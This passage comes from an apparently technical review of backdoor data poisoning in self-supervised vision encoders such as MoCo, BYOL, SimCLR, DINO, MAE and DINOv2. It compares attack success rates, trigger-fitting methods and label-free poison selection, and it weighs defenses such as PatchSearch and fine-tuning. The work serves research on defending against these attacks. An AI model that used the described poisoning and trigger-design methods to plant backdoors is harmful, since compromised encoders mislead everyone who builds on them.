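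A second mechanism may contribute to the protection. The pasted crops come from the poisoned training set, so about 0.5% are from poisoned pictures, and some of these add the trigger to pictures of other categories. With the ordinary loss, the encoder must then match a goose picture with the trigger to one without it, so it learns to ignore the trigger. With the weighted loss, it must also partly match the triggered goose picture to the Rottweiler picture the trigger came from, which could explain why the weighted loss left more false positives. Pasting only crops from clean pictures would show how much of the protection comes from each mechanism.

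#### Black boxes and MAE's masks

The failure of black boxes might suggest that masking can't protect MAE either, but the two operations differ in several ways.

| | Black box in MoCo v3 | Masking in MAE |
|---|---|---|
| What disappears | One connected region | 75% of the patches, scattered at random |
| What the encoder receives | The whole picture, including the black area | Only the visible patches |
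| What usually remains of a trigger outside the box | All of it | About 4 of the 16 patches it touches |
| What training requires | Features that match another view | Reconstruction of the hidden pixels |

A black box placed over part of an image tends to either miss the trigger or cover a large connected part of it. When it misses, the encoder can still match the views using the complete trigger. MAE usually receives fragments of the trigger and has to predict the rest.

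The ablation therefore shows that covering one region doesn't protect MoCo v3, but it leaves open whether giving the model only a quarter of the patches would. Training MoCo v3 that way, with its own loss and the same trigger, would test whether scattered masking alone can weaken the backdoor.

#### The gap between methods remains

If one two-view method is more vulnerable than another only because it relies more on local regions, i-CutMix should narrow the gap between them. Tejankar and colleagues added i-CutMix to three encoders and averaged the results for each over ten target categories at a 0.5% poison rate.

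| Encoder | False positives without i-CutMix | False positives with i-CutMix | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2, ResNet-18 | 703 | 124 | 18% |
| BYOL, ResNet-18 | 2,080 | 365 | 18% |
| MoCo v3, ViT-B | 1,709 | 242 | 14% |

The attack became much weaker on all three, but BYOL still had almost exactly three times as many false positives as MoCo v2, so the local focus that i-CutMix reduces doesn't seem to cause the gap. Li and colleagues also found that SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam differed in ASR even with the same augmentations, which suggests that augmentations alone don't explain the differences between methods.

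### Blur and color changes

Blur matters most for faint triggers. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* tests the effect of blur directly on ImageNet-100 with SimSiam. The frequency trigger from CTRL had an attack success rate of 35.6% without blur and 1.0% with it, the same level as a clean encoder. Blur lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than three points.

Blur is therefore a likely reason CTRL nearly failed in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*. A pretraining method can look resistant to this trigger just because its usual augmentations include blur.

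Other training details had almost as large an effect. On CIFAR-10, CTRL's ASR on SimCLR was 85.3% in Li and colleagues' experiment and 32.2% in the bi-level study, although both used the same type of loss, the same four kinds of augmentation and the same poison rate. The bi-level study attributes the 53-point difference to its implementation, which produced an encoder with about 90% accuracy instead of 80%.

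*Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self supervised Learning* offers a more general explanation for the failure of faint triggers. Suppose an encoder $F$ has learned to ignore its augmentations perfectly. For every picture $x$ and any two augmentations $A_1$ and $A_2$ from the training set of augmentations, the similarity $s$ between the features is then

$$s\big(F(A_1(x)),\,F(A_2(x))\big) = 1$$

If adding the trigger has the same effect as one of these augmentations, a triggered goose must have the same features as any other augmented goose, so the classifier can't tell them apart. That trigger therefore can't create a backdoor, whichever two-view loss was used to train the encoder.

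Real encoders don't meet the condition exactly, and the most successful triggers aren't among the usual augmentations. The paper argues that encoders also learn to ignore changes that resemble their augmentations. The team tested this with attacks that modify a trained encoder directly, so a shortage of poisoned images couldn't explain a failure. Averaged over six pairs of datasets, the ASR was 10.9% for a slight warping of the image, 21.5% and 25.9% for two photo filters, and 96.9% for a visible patch.

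The frequency trigger fits the argument less well. Its results averaged 29.3% but ranged from 3.3% to 98.0%, depending on the datasets. The trigger was the same throughout, so its similarity to the augmentations can't be the only factor.

By default, MAE doesn't change the colors of its training images or train its encoder to give two versions of a picture the same features. It therefore lacks this protection against triggers that resemble a color change. But learning a very faint trigger would barely reduce its reconstruction loss, so how vulnerable MAE is remains an open question.

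### Triggers fitted to the training

If methods differ mainly because a fixed trigger suits some recipes better than others, the differences should shrink when the attacker adapts the trigger. Three attacks offer evidence on this, each with a different principle:

- Bi-level trigger optimization (BLTO) simulates two-view training on poisoned data and adjusts a faint, image-dependent trigger so that triggered pictures stay close to the target category throughout.
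- INACTIVE, the invisible trigger from *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self supervised Learning*, gives triggered pictures colors that differ from those the augmentations produce. The attacker adjusts the encoder along with the trigger.
- Noisy Alignment uses random cropping to pair a triggered, unrelated picture with a picture of the target category, so that the encoder learns to follow the trigger and disregard the rest.

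The table gives ASRs by pretraining method. The attacks are not directly comparable with one another, because only INACTIVE assumes control over training.

| Attack and dataset | Poison rate | Control over training | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam | MoCo v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLTO, CIFAR-10 | 1% | No | 91.3% | 94.8% | 84.6% | – |
| BLTO, CIFAR-100 | 1% | No | 90.4% | 92.1% | 86.2% | – |
| BLTO, ImageNet-100 | 1% | No | 96.5% | 99.8% | 98.6% | – |
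| INACTIVE, CIFAR-10 | Not applicable | Yes | 100.0% | 99.99% | 99.99% | – |
| Noisy Alignment, after PatchSearch filtering | Up to 0.5% | No | – | – | 77.1% | 61.0% |

All the methods in the table are highly vulnerable to at least one of these attacks. On two of the three datasets, ASR varies less between methods for BLTO than for the fixed triggers. On CIFAR-100, the gap between the highest and lowest ASR was 31 points for Saha and colleagues' patch, 32 for CTRL and 6 for BLTO. The corresponding gaps were 8, 11 and 3 points on ImageNet-100, and 8, 11 and 10 points on CIFAR-10, where BLTO's gap was about as large as the others.

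Some of this narrowing is inevitable because results close to 100% have little room to differ. The INACTIVE results don't show which method is most vulnerable. They also provide little evidence about pretraining losses in general, since the attacker changes the finished encoder with a separate loss.

Zhang and colleagues tested CorruptEncoder, an attack tailored only to random cropping, on MoCo v2 and MSF with three pretraining datasets. Neither method was consistently more vulnerable. The ASRs for MoCo v2 and MSF, respectively, were 96.9% and 91.0% on a set of ImageNet classes, 93.4% and 93.5% on everyday scenes, and 93.2% and 99.8% on a dataset of places. By contrast, under Saha and colleagues' fixed patch, MSF had almost twice as many false positives as MoCo v2.

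#### What the trigger has to be fitted to

BLTO's ablations help separate the effect of augmentations from that of the rest of training. One ablation fits the trigger to random augmentations but doesn't simulate how an encoder learns from the poisoned data. The table also includes Narcissus, a trigger designed for training with labels. The last column is the gap between the highest and lowest ASR on CIFAR-10.

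| Trigger | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 73.0% | 58.6% | 3.5% | 70 |
| BLTO without simulated training | 72.0% | 60.1% | 17.4% | 55 |
| BLTO, simulating SimSiam | 91.3% | 94.8% | 84.6% | 10 |
| BLTO, simulating BYOL | 72.0% | 76.4% | 74.1% | 4 |
| BLTO, simulating SimCLR | 91.5% | 78.6% | 87.6% | 13 |

Fitting the trigger to the augmentations alone left a gap of 55 points, which shrank to between 4 and 13 points only when the attacker also simulated training. The encoder's response to the poison during training therefore also matters, and that response depends partly on the loss.

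The methods' vulnerability ranking also depends on which method was used to fit the trigger. BYOL was the most vulnerable to a trigger fitted with SimSiam, with an ASR of 94.8%, and the least vulnerable to one fitted with SimCLR. The SimCLR result therefore can't reflect a general resistance in BYOL. Small gaps deserve little weight, because the BLTO study gives BYOL's ASR for the same SimSiam attack as 94.8% in one table and 97.2% in another.

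On ImageNet-100, a trigger fitted with a ResNet-34 reached 96.5% against SimCLR on that network and still reached 82.7% on a small Vision Transformer (ViT).

BLTO's success also seems to depend on the loss. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, its ASR rose with the temperature, from 10.2% at 0.1 to 12.2% at 0.2, 26.8% at 0.5 and 81.9% at 0.8. This trend fits the idea that negatives can protect an encoder if the temperature is low enough.

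But the series conflicts with the main result of 91.3%. The study reports a temperature of 0.2 for the SimCLR experiment it uses to show that the attack works, yet in the series the ASR at that temperature is close to chance. The series is only suggestive until someone repeats it. The study's MoCo table is unusable because it lists an ASR of 90.9% for an encoder without a backdoor.

#### The argument behind Noisy Alignment

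Noisy Alignment addresses a weakness of the earlier attacks. At test time the trigger appears on a goose or a panda, whose own features may outweigh it. Let $u$ be the features of a target picture, scaled to length 1, and $v$ those of the triggered panda. The part of $v$ that points toward the target has length $\alpha = v \cdot u$, and the remainder is $v_\perp = v - \alpha u$. Their similarity is

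$$\cos(v,u) = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + \lVert v_\perp \rVert^2}}$$

The similarity rises if $\alpha$ grows or if $v_\perp$, which contains the panda's own features, shrinks. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* treats these as two separate goals and says earlier attacks were weak because they neglected the second. They are the same goal when features have length 1, as they do in contrastive methods, because $\alpha^2 + \lVert v_\perp \rVert^2 = 1$ and one part can't grow without the other shrinking.

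The formula therefore doesn't explain the attack's advantage, but the training pairs might. Saha and colleagues' poisoned pictures always show the trigger on the target category, so the encoder never has to favor the trigger over a different object. Noisy Alignment supplies pairs in which it must. Pasted crops with the ordinary loss instead train the encoder to favor the rest of the picture over the pasted piece. The Noisy Alignment paper reports ASR improvements of 1.2% to 45.9% over earlier attacks on ImageNet-100.

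#### No results for DINO or MAE

The BLTO experiments cover SimCLR, BYOL, SimSiam and MoCo. INACTIVE adds SwAV, which matches views through cluster assignments, and CLIP, which trains on image-text pairs. Neither study tested DINO or MAE, and there are no known results for Noisy Alignment on either. Zhang and colleagues tested CorruptEncoder on MoCo v2, SimCLR, MSF and SwAV.

Running CorruptEncoder, Noisy Alignment and BLTO unchanged on MAE would be a weak test. The first two rely on training that matches two crops, and BLTO simulates a two-view loss, so a low ASR on MAE could simply reflect a trigger fitted to the wrong kind of training. A fairer comparison would fit one trigger to MAE's reconstruction objective and another to a two-view method, then test both triggers on both encoders with the same network and poison rate.

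## DINO and the encoders that followed it, 2024–2026

Researchers have tested DINO much less than the methods it resembles. In what appears to be the only published comparison with other two-view methods, one attack had a success rate (ASR) of 55.0% on DINO and 69.8% on MoCo v3. But the DINO encoder classified only about 44% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 71% for MoCo v3, so its lower ASR may be due to poor training. In 2026, another team reported an average ASR of 99.2% on a far more accurate DINO encoder, assuming the attacker controls pretraining. No published experiment appears to have poisoned the pretraining data of iBOT, DINOv2, DINOv3 or I-JEPA.

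### Choosing pictures without labels

The comparison comes from *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024). In the standard attack, the attacker puts the trigger on pictures of one category, and so has to know which pictures belong to it. Wang and colleagues consider an attacker who doesn't know this, for example someone who distributes an unofficial copy of a specialist dataset, such as 500,000 electron-microscope images of cells, without the expertise to label them.

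Two proposed methods for finding pictures of the same category both use features from an encoder pretrained on unlabeled images, by default a SimCLR encoder.

The attacker sorts the features into groups with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and poisons pictures from the smallest group that contains enough of them. Pictures in smaller groups tend to share a class more often. The method is unstable. In some runs on CIFAR-10, only about 20% of the chosen pictures shared a class, compared with about 10% for a random choice.

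**Contrastive selection.** The attacker gives each picture $x$ a score:

$$\ell(x) = \sum_{x^+ \in P_x} f(x)\cdot f(x^+) \; - \sum_{x' \in N_x} f(x)\cdot f(x')$$

Here $f$ gives the features, $P_x$ contains the $M$ pictures most similar to $x$, and $N_x$ contains the next $M$. A high score means $x$ belongs to a tight group with a clear gap around it. The attacker poisons the group $P_x$ with the highest score, which is always the same group for a given encoder.

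On ImageNet-100, 99.7% of the images that contrastive selection chose belonged to one class, compared with 94.3% for clustering. Both sums in the selection score were necessary. With only the first, 38.8% of the images shared a class and the attack success rate (ASR) on SimCLR was 1.8%. With only the second, 44.4% shared a class and the ASR was 3.3%. The full score gave an ASR of 74.5%.

Wang and colleagues derive the score from a principle about mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. They argue that the attacker should maximize the mutual information between a picture $X$ and a variable $S$ that records whether the picture is poisoned. But the picture completely determines $S$, so

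$$I(X;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid X) = H(S)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. $H(S)$ depends only on the poison rate. It is the same for 600 pictures of one dog breed as for 600 random pictures, so the principle can't favor one choice over the other. The method works because the encoder gives pictures of the same category similar features.

### Six methods under one attack

For ImageNet-100, the team pretrained on 90% of the training images and used the remaining 10%, with labels, to train a linear classifier. They poisoned 0.6% of the pretraining images (about 690, or 60% of one class). The trigger was a fixed square placed at a random position, a sixth as wide as the image and less than 3% of its area.

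The main experiments used a ResNet-18 for SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and Barlow Twins. Barlow Twins matches two views and also makes different features uncorrelated, which prevents collapse without negatives or a predictor. The team later added DINO and MoCo v3. The table shows accuracy for the encoders attacked with contrastive selection.

| Method | Accuracy on ordinary images | ASR, random pictures | ASR, clustering | ASR, contrastive selection |
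|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 61.5% | 1.2% | 40.3% | 74.5% |
| MoCo v2 | 70.9% | 0.9% | 12.3% | 50.4% |
| BYOL | 67.2% | 6.5% | 23.7% | 72.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 70.1% | 0.9% | 19.8% | 73.9% |
| MoCo v3 | 71.3% | Not tested | 36.8% | 69.8% |
| DINO | 44.2% | Not tested | 21.4% | 55.0% |

DINO's attack success rate was about 15 points lower than MoCo v3's in both attacks. MoCo v2's rate was lower still in both, and its accuracy on ordinary images was far better than DINO's.

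MoCo v3 was considerably more vulnerable than the older MoCo v2, although their accuracies were almost the same. Tejankar and colleagues also found MoCo v3 more vulnerable, using a different trigger and different target categories.

On CIFAR-10, the team tested only the four original methods. They used a square 3 pixels wide to poison 6% of the images, which was again 60% of a class.

| Method | ASR, clustering | ASR, contrastive selection |
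|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 98.8% | 88.2% |
| MoCo v2 | 44.0% | 62.1% |
| BYOL | 47.9% | 41.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 19.7% | 44.3% |

SimCLR had the highest ASR in all four attacks across the two datasets, which is further evidence that negatives don't reliably protect an encoder. The attacker used SimCLR features to choose the pictures, which might have favored SimCLR. This can't have mattered much for contrastive selection on ImageNet-100, because choosing pictures of the same class by their true labels gave almost the same ASR, 75.0%.

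The ranking of the other three methods varied by attack. Barlow Twins' 19.7% also understates the damage. Its accuracy on triggered images fell to 40.3%, slightly below MoCo v2's 41.4%, so the trigger must have sent many images to wrong classes other than the target.

### Does DINO resist the attack?

The main reason for doubt is DINO's low accuracy of 44% on only 100 classes. In the original DINO paper, it was more accurate than BYOL and MoCo v2 on the full ImageNet, so the low figure suggests that the settings suited it badly or that training was too short.

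A weak encoder may learn the trigger less well, and it may also group the target category too loosely for triggered images to fall within it. Tejankar and colleagues' early BYOL checkpoints, with about 43% accuracy, produced few false positives, and later ones produced many more. DINO's ASR might likewise rise with better training, though BYOL's false positives fell for a time after their peak.

Accuracy on triggered images gives a different impression of DINO's resistance:

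| Method | Clustering: accuracy, ordinary → triggered | Share lost | Contrastive selection: accuracy, ordinary → triggered | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 62.2% → 34.7% | 44% | 61.5% → 19.3% | 69% |
| MoCo v2 | 71.2% → 59.4% | 17% | 70.9% → 38.9% | 45% |
| BYOL | 67.0% → 51.6% | 23% | 67.2% → 22.9% | 66% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2% → 56.8% | 20% | 70.1% → 23.2% | 67% |
| MoCo v3 | 71.5% → 46.9% | 34% | 71.3% → 26.5% | 63% |
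| DINO | 43.0% → 23.4% | 46% | 44.2% → 15.2% | 66% |

Relative to its accuracy on ordinary images, DINO lost more than MoCo v3 in both attacks and the most of all six methods under clustering. Some of this loss may be unrelated to the backdoor, because a weak encoder could be more easily confused by any square pasted on a picture. The team did not test a clean DINO encoder or one with randomly chosen poisons.

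The comparison has other gaps:

- **Architecture.** Wang and colleagues don't state which network they used for DINO and MoCo v3. It may have been the ResNet-18 of the main experiments or a Vision Transformer (ViT), and the two methods may not have shared one.
- **Repeated runs.** They give a single ASR for each method and attack, without error bars. In other studies, results for the same method changed by 20 points or more between experiments.
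- **Target categories.** Each attack had one target category, so the DINO results cover at most two.

The attack's success depends heavily on which class is chosen. The team used the true labels to poison SimCLR's pretraining data with images from exactly one class. The attack success rate (ASR) was 53.5% for the class found by clustering and 75.0% for the class found by contrastive selection. This 21.5-point gap accounts for most of the 34-point difference between the two attacks on SimCLR. A comparison averaged over ten classes could therefore give a different gap between DINO and MoCo v3.

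These results show that DINO can acquire a strong backdoor from a small share of poisoned images, but they aren't enough to conclude that it is more resistant than MoCo v3.

### Fine-tuning and filtering

The study also adds evidence on fine-tuning, which complicates the comparisons with MAE. The team fine-tuned the whole poisoned SimCLR network on the clean labeled images, for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet-100.

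| Dataset | Selection | ASR, linear classifier | ASR, fine-tuned | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clustering | 98.8% | 83.2% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10 | Contrastive | 88.2% | 70.4% | 20% |
| ImageNet-100 | Clustering | 40.3% | 4.2% | 90% |
| ImageNet-100 | Contrastive | 74.5% | 24.6% | 67% |

In one of these four cases, fine-tuning removed more than four fifths of the backdoor, the share needed to explain the gap between MoCo v2 and MAE in Saha and colleagues' 2022 test. Fine-tuning alone could therefore explain a low ASR like MAE's, although this team used about ten times as many labels as the 2022 test did. The results also suggest that fine-tuning removes a larger share of a weak backdoor than of a strong one, at least on ImageNet-100.

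Tejankar and colleagues' filter, PatchSearch, worked better than fine-tuning. On ImageNet-100, it lowered the attack success rate to 2.4% when the attacker chose pictures without labels and to 1.7% when the attacker chose them by their true labels. Poisons chosen without labels were therefore slightly harder to filter out.

### What DINO's design might do to a trigger

DINO's small crops, centering and sharpening could each affect a backdoor. No published experiment has isolated their effects, so the following arguments are untested.

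#### Small crops

Small crops often miss the trigger. Suppose the image has width 1, a square crop has width $s$ and the trigger has width $t$, with both placed at random. The probability that the crop contains the whole trigger is

$$p = \left(\frac{s-t}{1-t}\right)^2$$

For a trigger a sixth as wide as the image, $p$ is 65% for a crop covering 70% of the area and 11% for one covering 20%. The next table uses these two sizes for DINO's large and small crops. It compares DINO, which has 18 loss terms per image, with an ordinary two-view method whose crops cover 60% of the area, and treats all crops as independent.

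| | Trigger in both crops | In one crop | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary two-view method | 28% | 50% | 22% |
| DINO with eight small crops | 11% | 60% | 29% |

In an experiment by Saha and colleagues, MoCo v2 learned almost no backdoor when the trigger never appeared in both views. This suggests that DINO should be less vulnerable, because a smaller share of its comparisons have the trigger in both views.

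However, the teacher processes only the large crops and receives no gradient. When a small crop is paired with a large one and only one of them contains the trigger, the trigger is in the teacher's large crop about 93% of the time. The student then learns to match its output for a clean crop of a dog to the teacher's output for a crop with the trigger. This doesn't train the student to ignore the trigger, because the student's crop doesn't contain it. It may even pull the features of ordinary dog images toward those of triggered images, which would help the attacker.

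Occasionally a small crop isolates the trigger. In a crop covering 5% of the picture, this trigger fills more than half the area. The student is then trained to match the teacher's output for most of the dog picture using little more than the trigger. CorruptEncoder relies on a similar pair, a crop of the trigger and a crop of the target object. Small crops could therefore weaken or strengthen a backdoor, depending on which effect is larger.

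#### Centering and sharpening

At realistic poison rates, centering would barely suppress an output that the trigger activates, because it subtracts only the average teacher output. If the trigger raises one output by $\Delta$ on 0.6% of the pictures, the average rises by only $0.006\,\Delta$, so centering removes less than 1% of the increase.

Sharpening could amplify the trigger's effect. Suppose the trigger gives one output a lead of 0.1 over another. At a teacher temperature of 0.04, the first output becomes $e^{0.1/0.04} \approx 12$ times as probable as the second. At the student's temperature of 0.1, the ratio would be only about 2.7. Training pushes the student to match the teacher's sharper distribution, so a small response to the trigger can become a strong training signal.

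An encoder can respond strongly to the trigger without having a targeted backdoor. DINO has tens of thousands of outputs, and training could assign some to the trigger and others to the target category. Triggered images would then form their own group, which a classifier might assign to any class. Training DINO on the same poisons with different numbers of small crops and different teacher temperatures would show which of these effects matter.

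### A DINO encoder with a nearly perfect backdoor

In *The Platonic Defense*, Tuo Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked a ViT-B DINO encoder on the full ImageNet. The attack success rate averaged 99.18% across seven attacks, so no single attack can have had a rate below about 94%. Accuracy on images with the trigger averaged 0.60%. Accuracy on ordinary images was only slightly below 77.5%, so a DINO encoder can have a backdoor that almost always works and still produce good features.

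This is much stronger evidence of vulnerability than the 55% in the earlier study, but it doesn't measure what an attacker could achieve by planting a few pictures, because the threat model assumes an attacker who controls pretraining and can release the finished encoder. Five of the seven attacks, including CTRL, CorruptEncoder and Noisy Alignment, were originally data-poisoning methods. The other two, BadEncoder and DRUPE, change the training procedure.

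One of the seven is Saha and colleagues' patch attack. When they poisoned an entire class of the full ImageNet, the ASR on MoCo v2 was only 2.0%. *DEFUSE*, also by Tuo Chen and colleagues, reports an ASR of 51.2% for the patch attack on SimSiam with 650 poisoned images from ImageNet-100. An ASR of at least 94% on the full ImageNet is so much higher that the attacker's control over training probably contributed to it. The different architecture and pretraining method may also have contributed. Chen and colleagues did not run the seven attacks on another image-only pretraining method, so their results don't show whether DINO is more vulnerable than MoCo v3 or BYOL.

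### Altered data or altered weights?

Other 2026 work on backdoored vision encoders includes DINOv2, but none of it tests how DINOv2 responds to poisoned pretraining data.

| Work | Encoders attacked | What the attacker alters | Role of DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DEFUSE* | SimSiam and CLIP | Training data in four attacks, the training itself in three | Trusted reference |
| Chen and colleagues | DINO and CLIP | Pretraining, which the attacker controls | Trusted reference |
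| *Poison-then-Hide* | ResNets, CLIP and DINOv2 | Weights of a finished encoder | Attacked |

In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) start with pretrained encoders, including DINOv2. They use labeled examples of the user's likely task to train the encoder to link an optimized trigger to the attacker's target class. Then they suppress the backdoor so it stays dormant until the user fine-tunes the encoder on clean data.

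An attack of this kind can show that a DINOv2 network can store a backdoor, but not that DINOv2's own training would create one from unlabeled images, because the attacker's labels and loss teach the backdoor directly. Huang and colleagues also address a stage after pretraining, with a detector for triggered images sent to an encoder that may already have a backdoor.

*DEFUSE* and *The Platonic Defense* both assume that DINOv2 itself is clean. Chen and colleagues compare the suspect encoder's features with those of DINOv2 and SigLIP2, an image-text encoder, and treat disagreement as a sign of a backdoor. In a separate test with four reference encoders, the ASR stayed at zero when only DINOv2 was compromised but rose to 70.3% when SigLIP2 was compromised too. People who use DINOv2 only to check other encoders therefore also depend on its pretraining being secure.

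### Encoders that combine self-distillation and masking

iBOT and DINOv3, like DINOv2, add the prediction of hidden patches' features to DINO's matching of crops. I-JEPA doesn't match augmented views. Its encoder receives part of an image, and a second network predicts the features of other parts. A slowly updated copy of the encoder computes these features from the whole image.

These encoders learn to predict features that the network itself produces, and those features can change during training to give a trigger more weight. MAE reconstructs pixels, which stay the same throughout training. Masking therefore may not protect these encoders as it might MAE, and their vulnerability may not fall between that of DINO and MAE.

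In a Vision Transformer, the features of one patch also contain information about the rest of the image. If the teacher has begun to represent a poisoned image mainly by its trigger, the features of patches far from the trigger may reflect it too. The student must predict the teacher's features for hidden patches, so masking could spread the trigger's influence. Masking could also weaken the trigger by hiding parts of it from the student. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

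Like MAE, I-JEPA uses a single view, so an attack can't rely on two crops having matching features. But like DINO, it predicts features produced by a slowly updated network. If the visible part of an image contains the trigger and the hidden part contains a dog, the trigger could help predict the dog's features. We therefore can't infer how I-JEPA would respond from the weak results for small triggers on MAE.

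Similar performance on ordinary images isn't a reason to expect similar vulnerability either, because two encoders can organize those images in much the same way and still respond very differently to a trigger. Chen and colleagues found that encoders trained by very different methods agree substantially on which ordinary images are alike. Their defense relies on a backdoored encoder disagreeing with the others when the trigger is present.

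The newer encoders are also trained on far more data than the models in published poisoning tests. Meta pretrained DINOv2 on about 142 million images. Poisoning 0.6% of them would mean altering about 850,000 images, compared with 690 in the ImageNet-100 test. Altering only 690 would give a poison rate of about 0.0005%, far below any rate tested on DINO.

Meta also selected web images that resembled pictures in existing curated datasets, and removed near-duplicates. Adding a small square to a picture might not change it enough to keep it out of the selection, but an attacker couldn't be sure how many poisoned pictures would remain. To test this, researchers would need to put poisoned pictures through both selection and pretraining.
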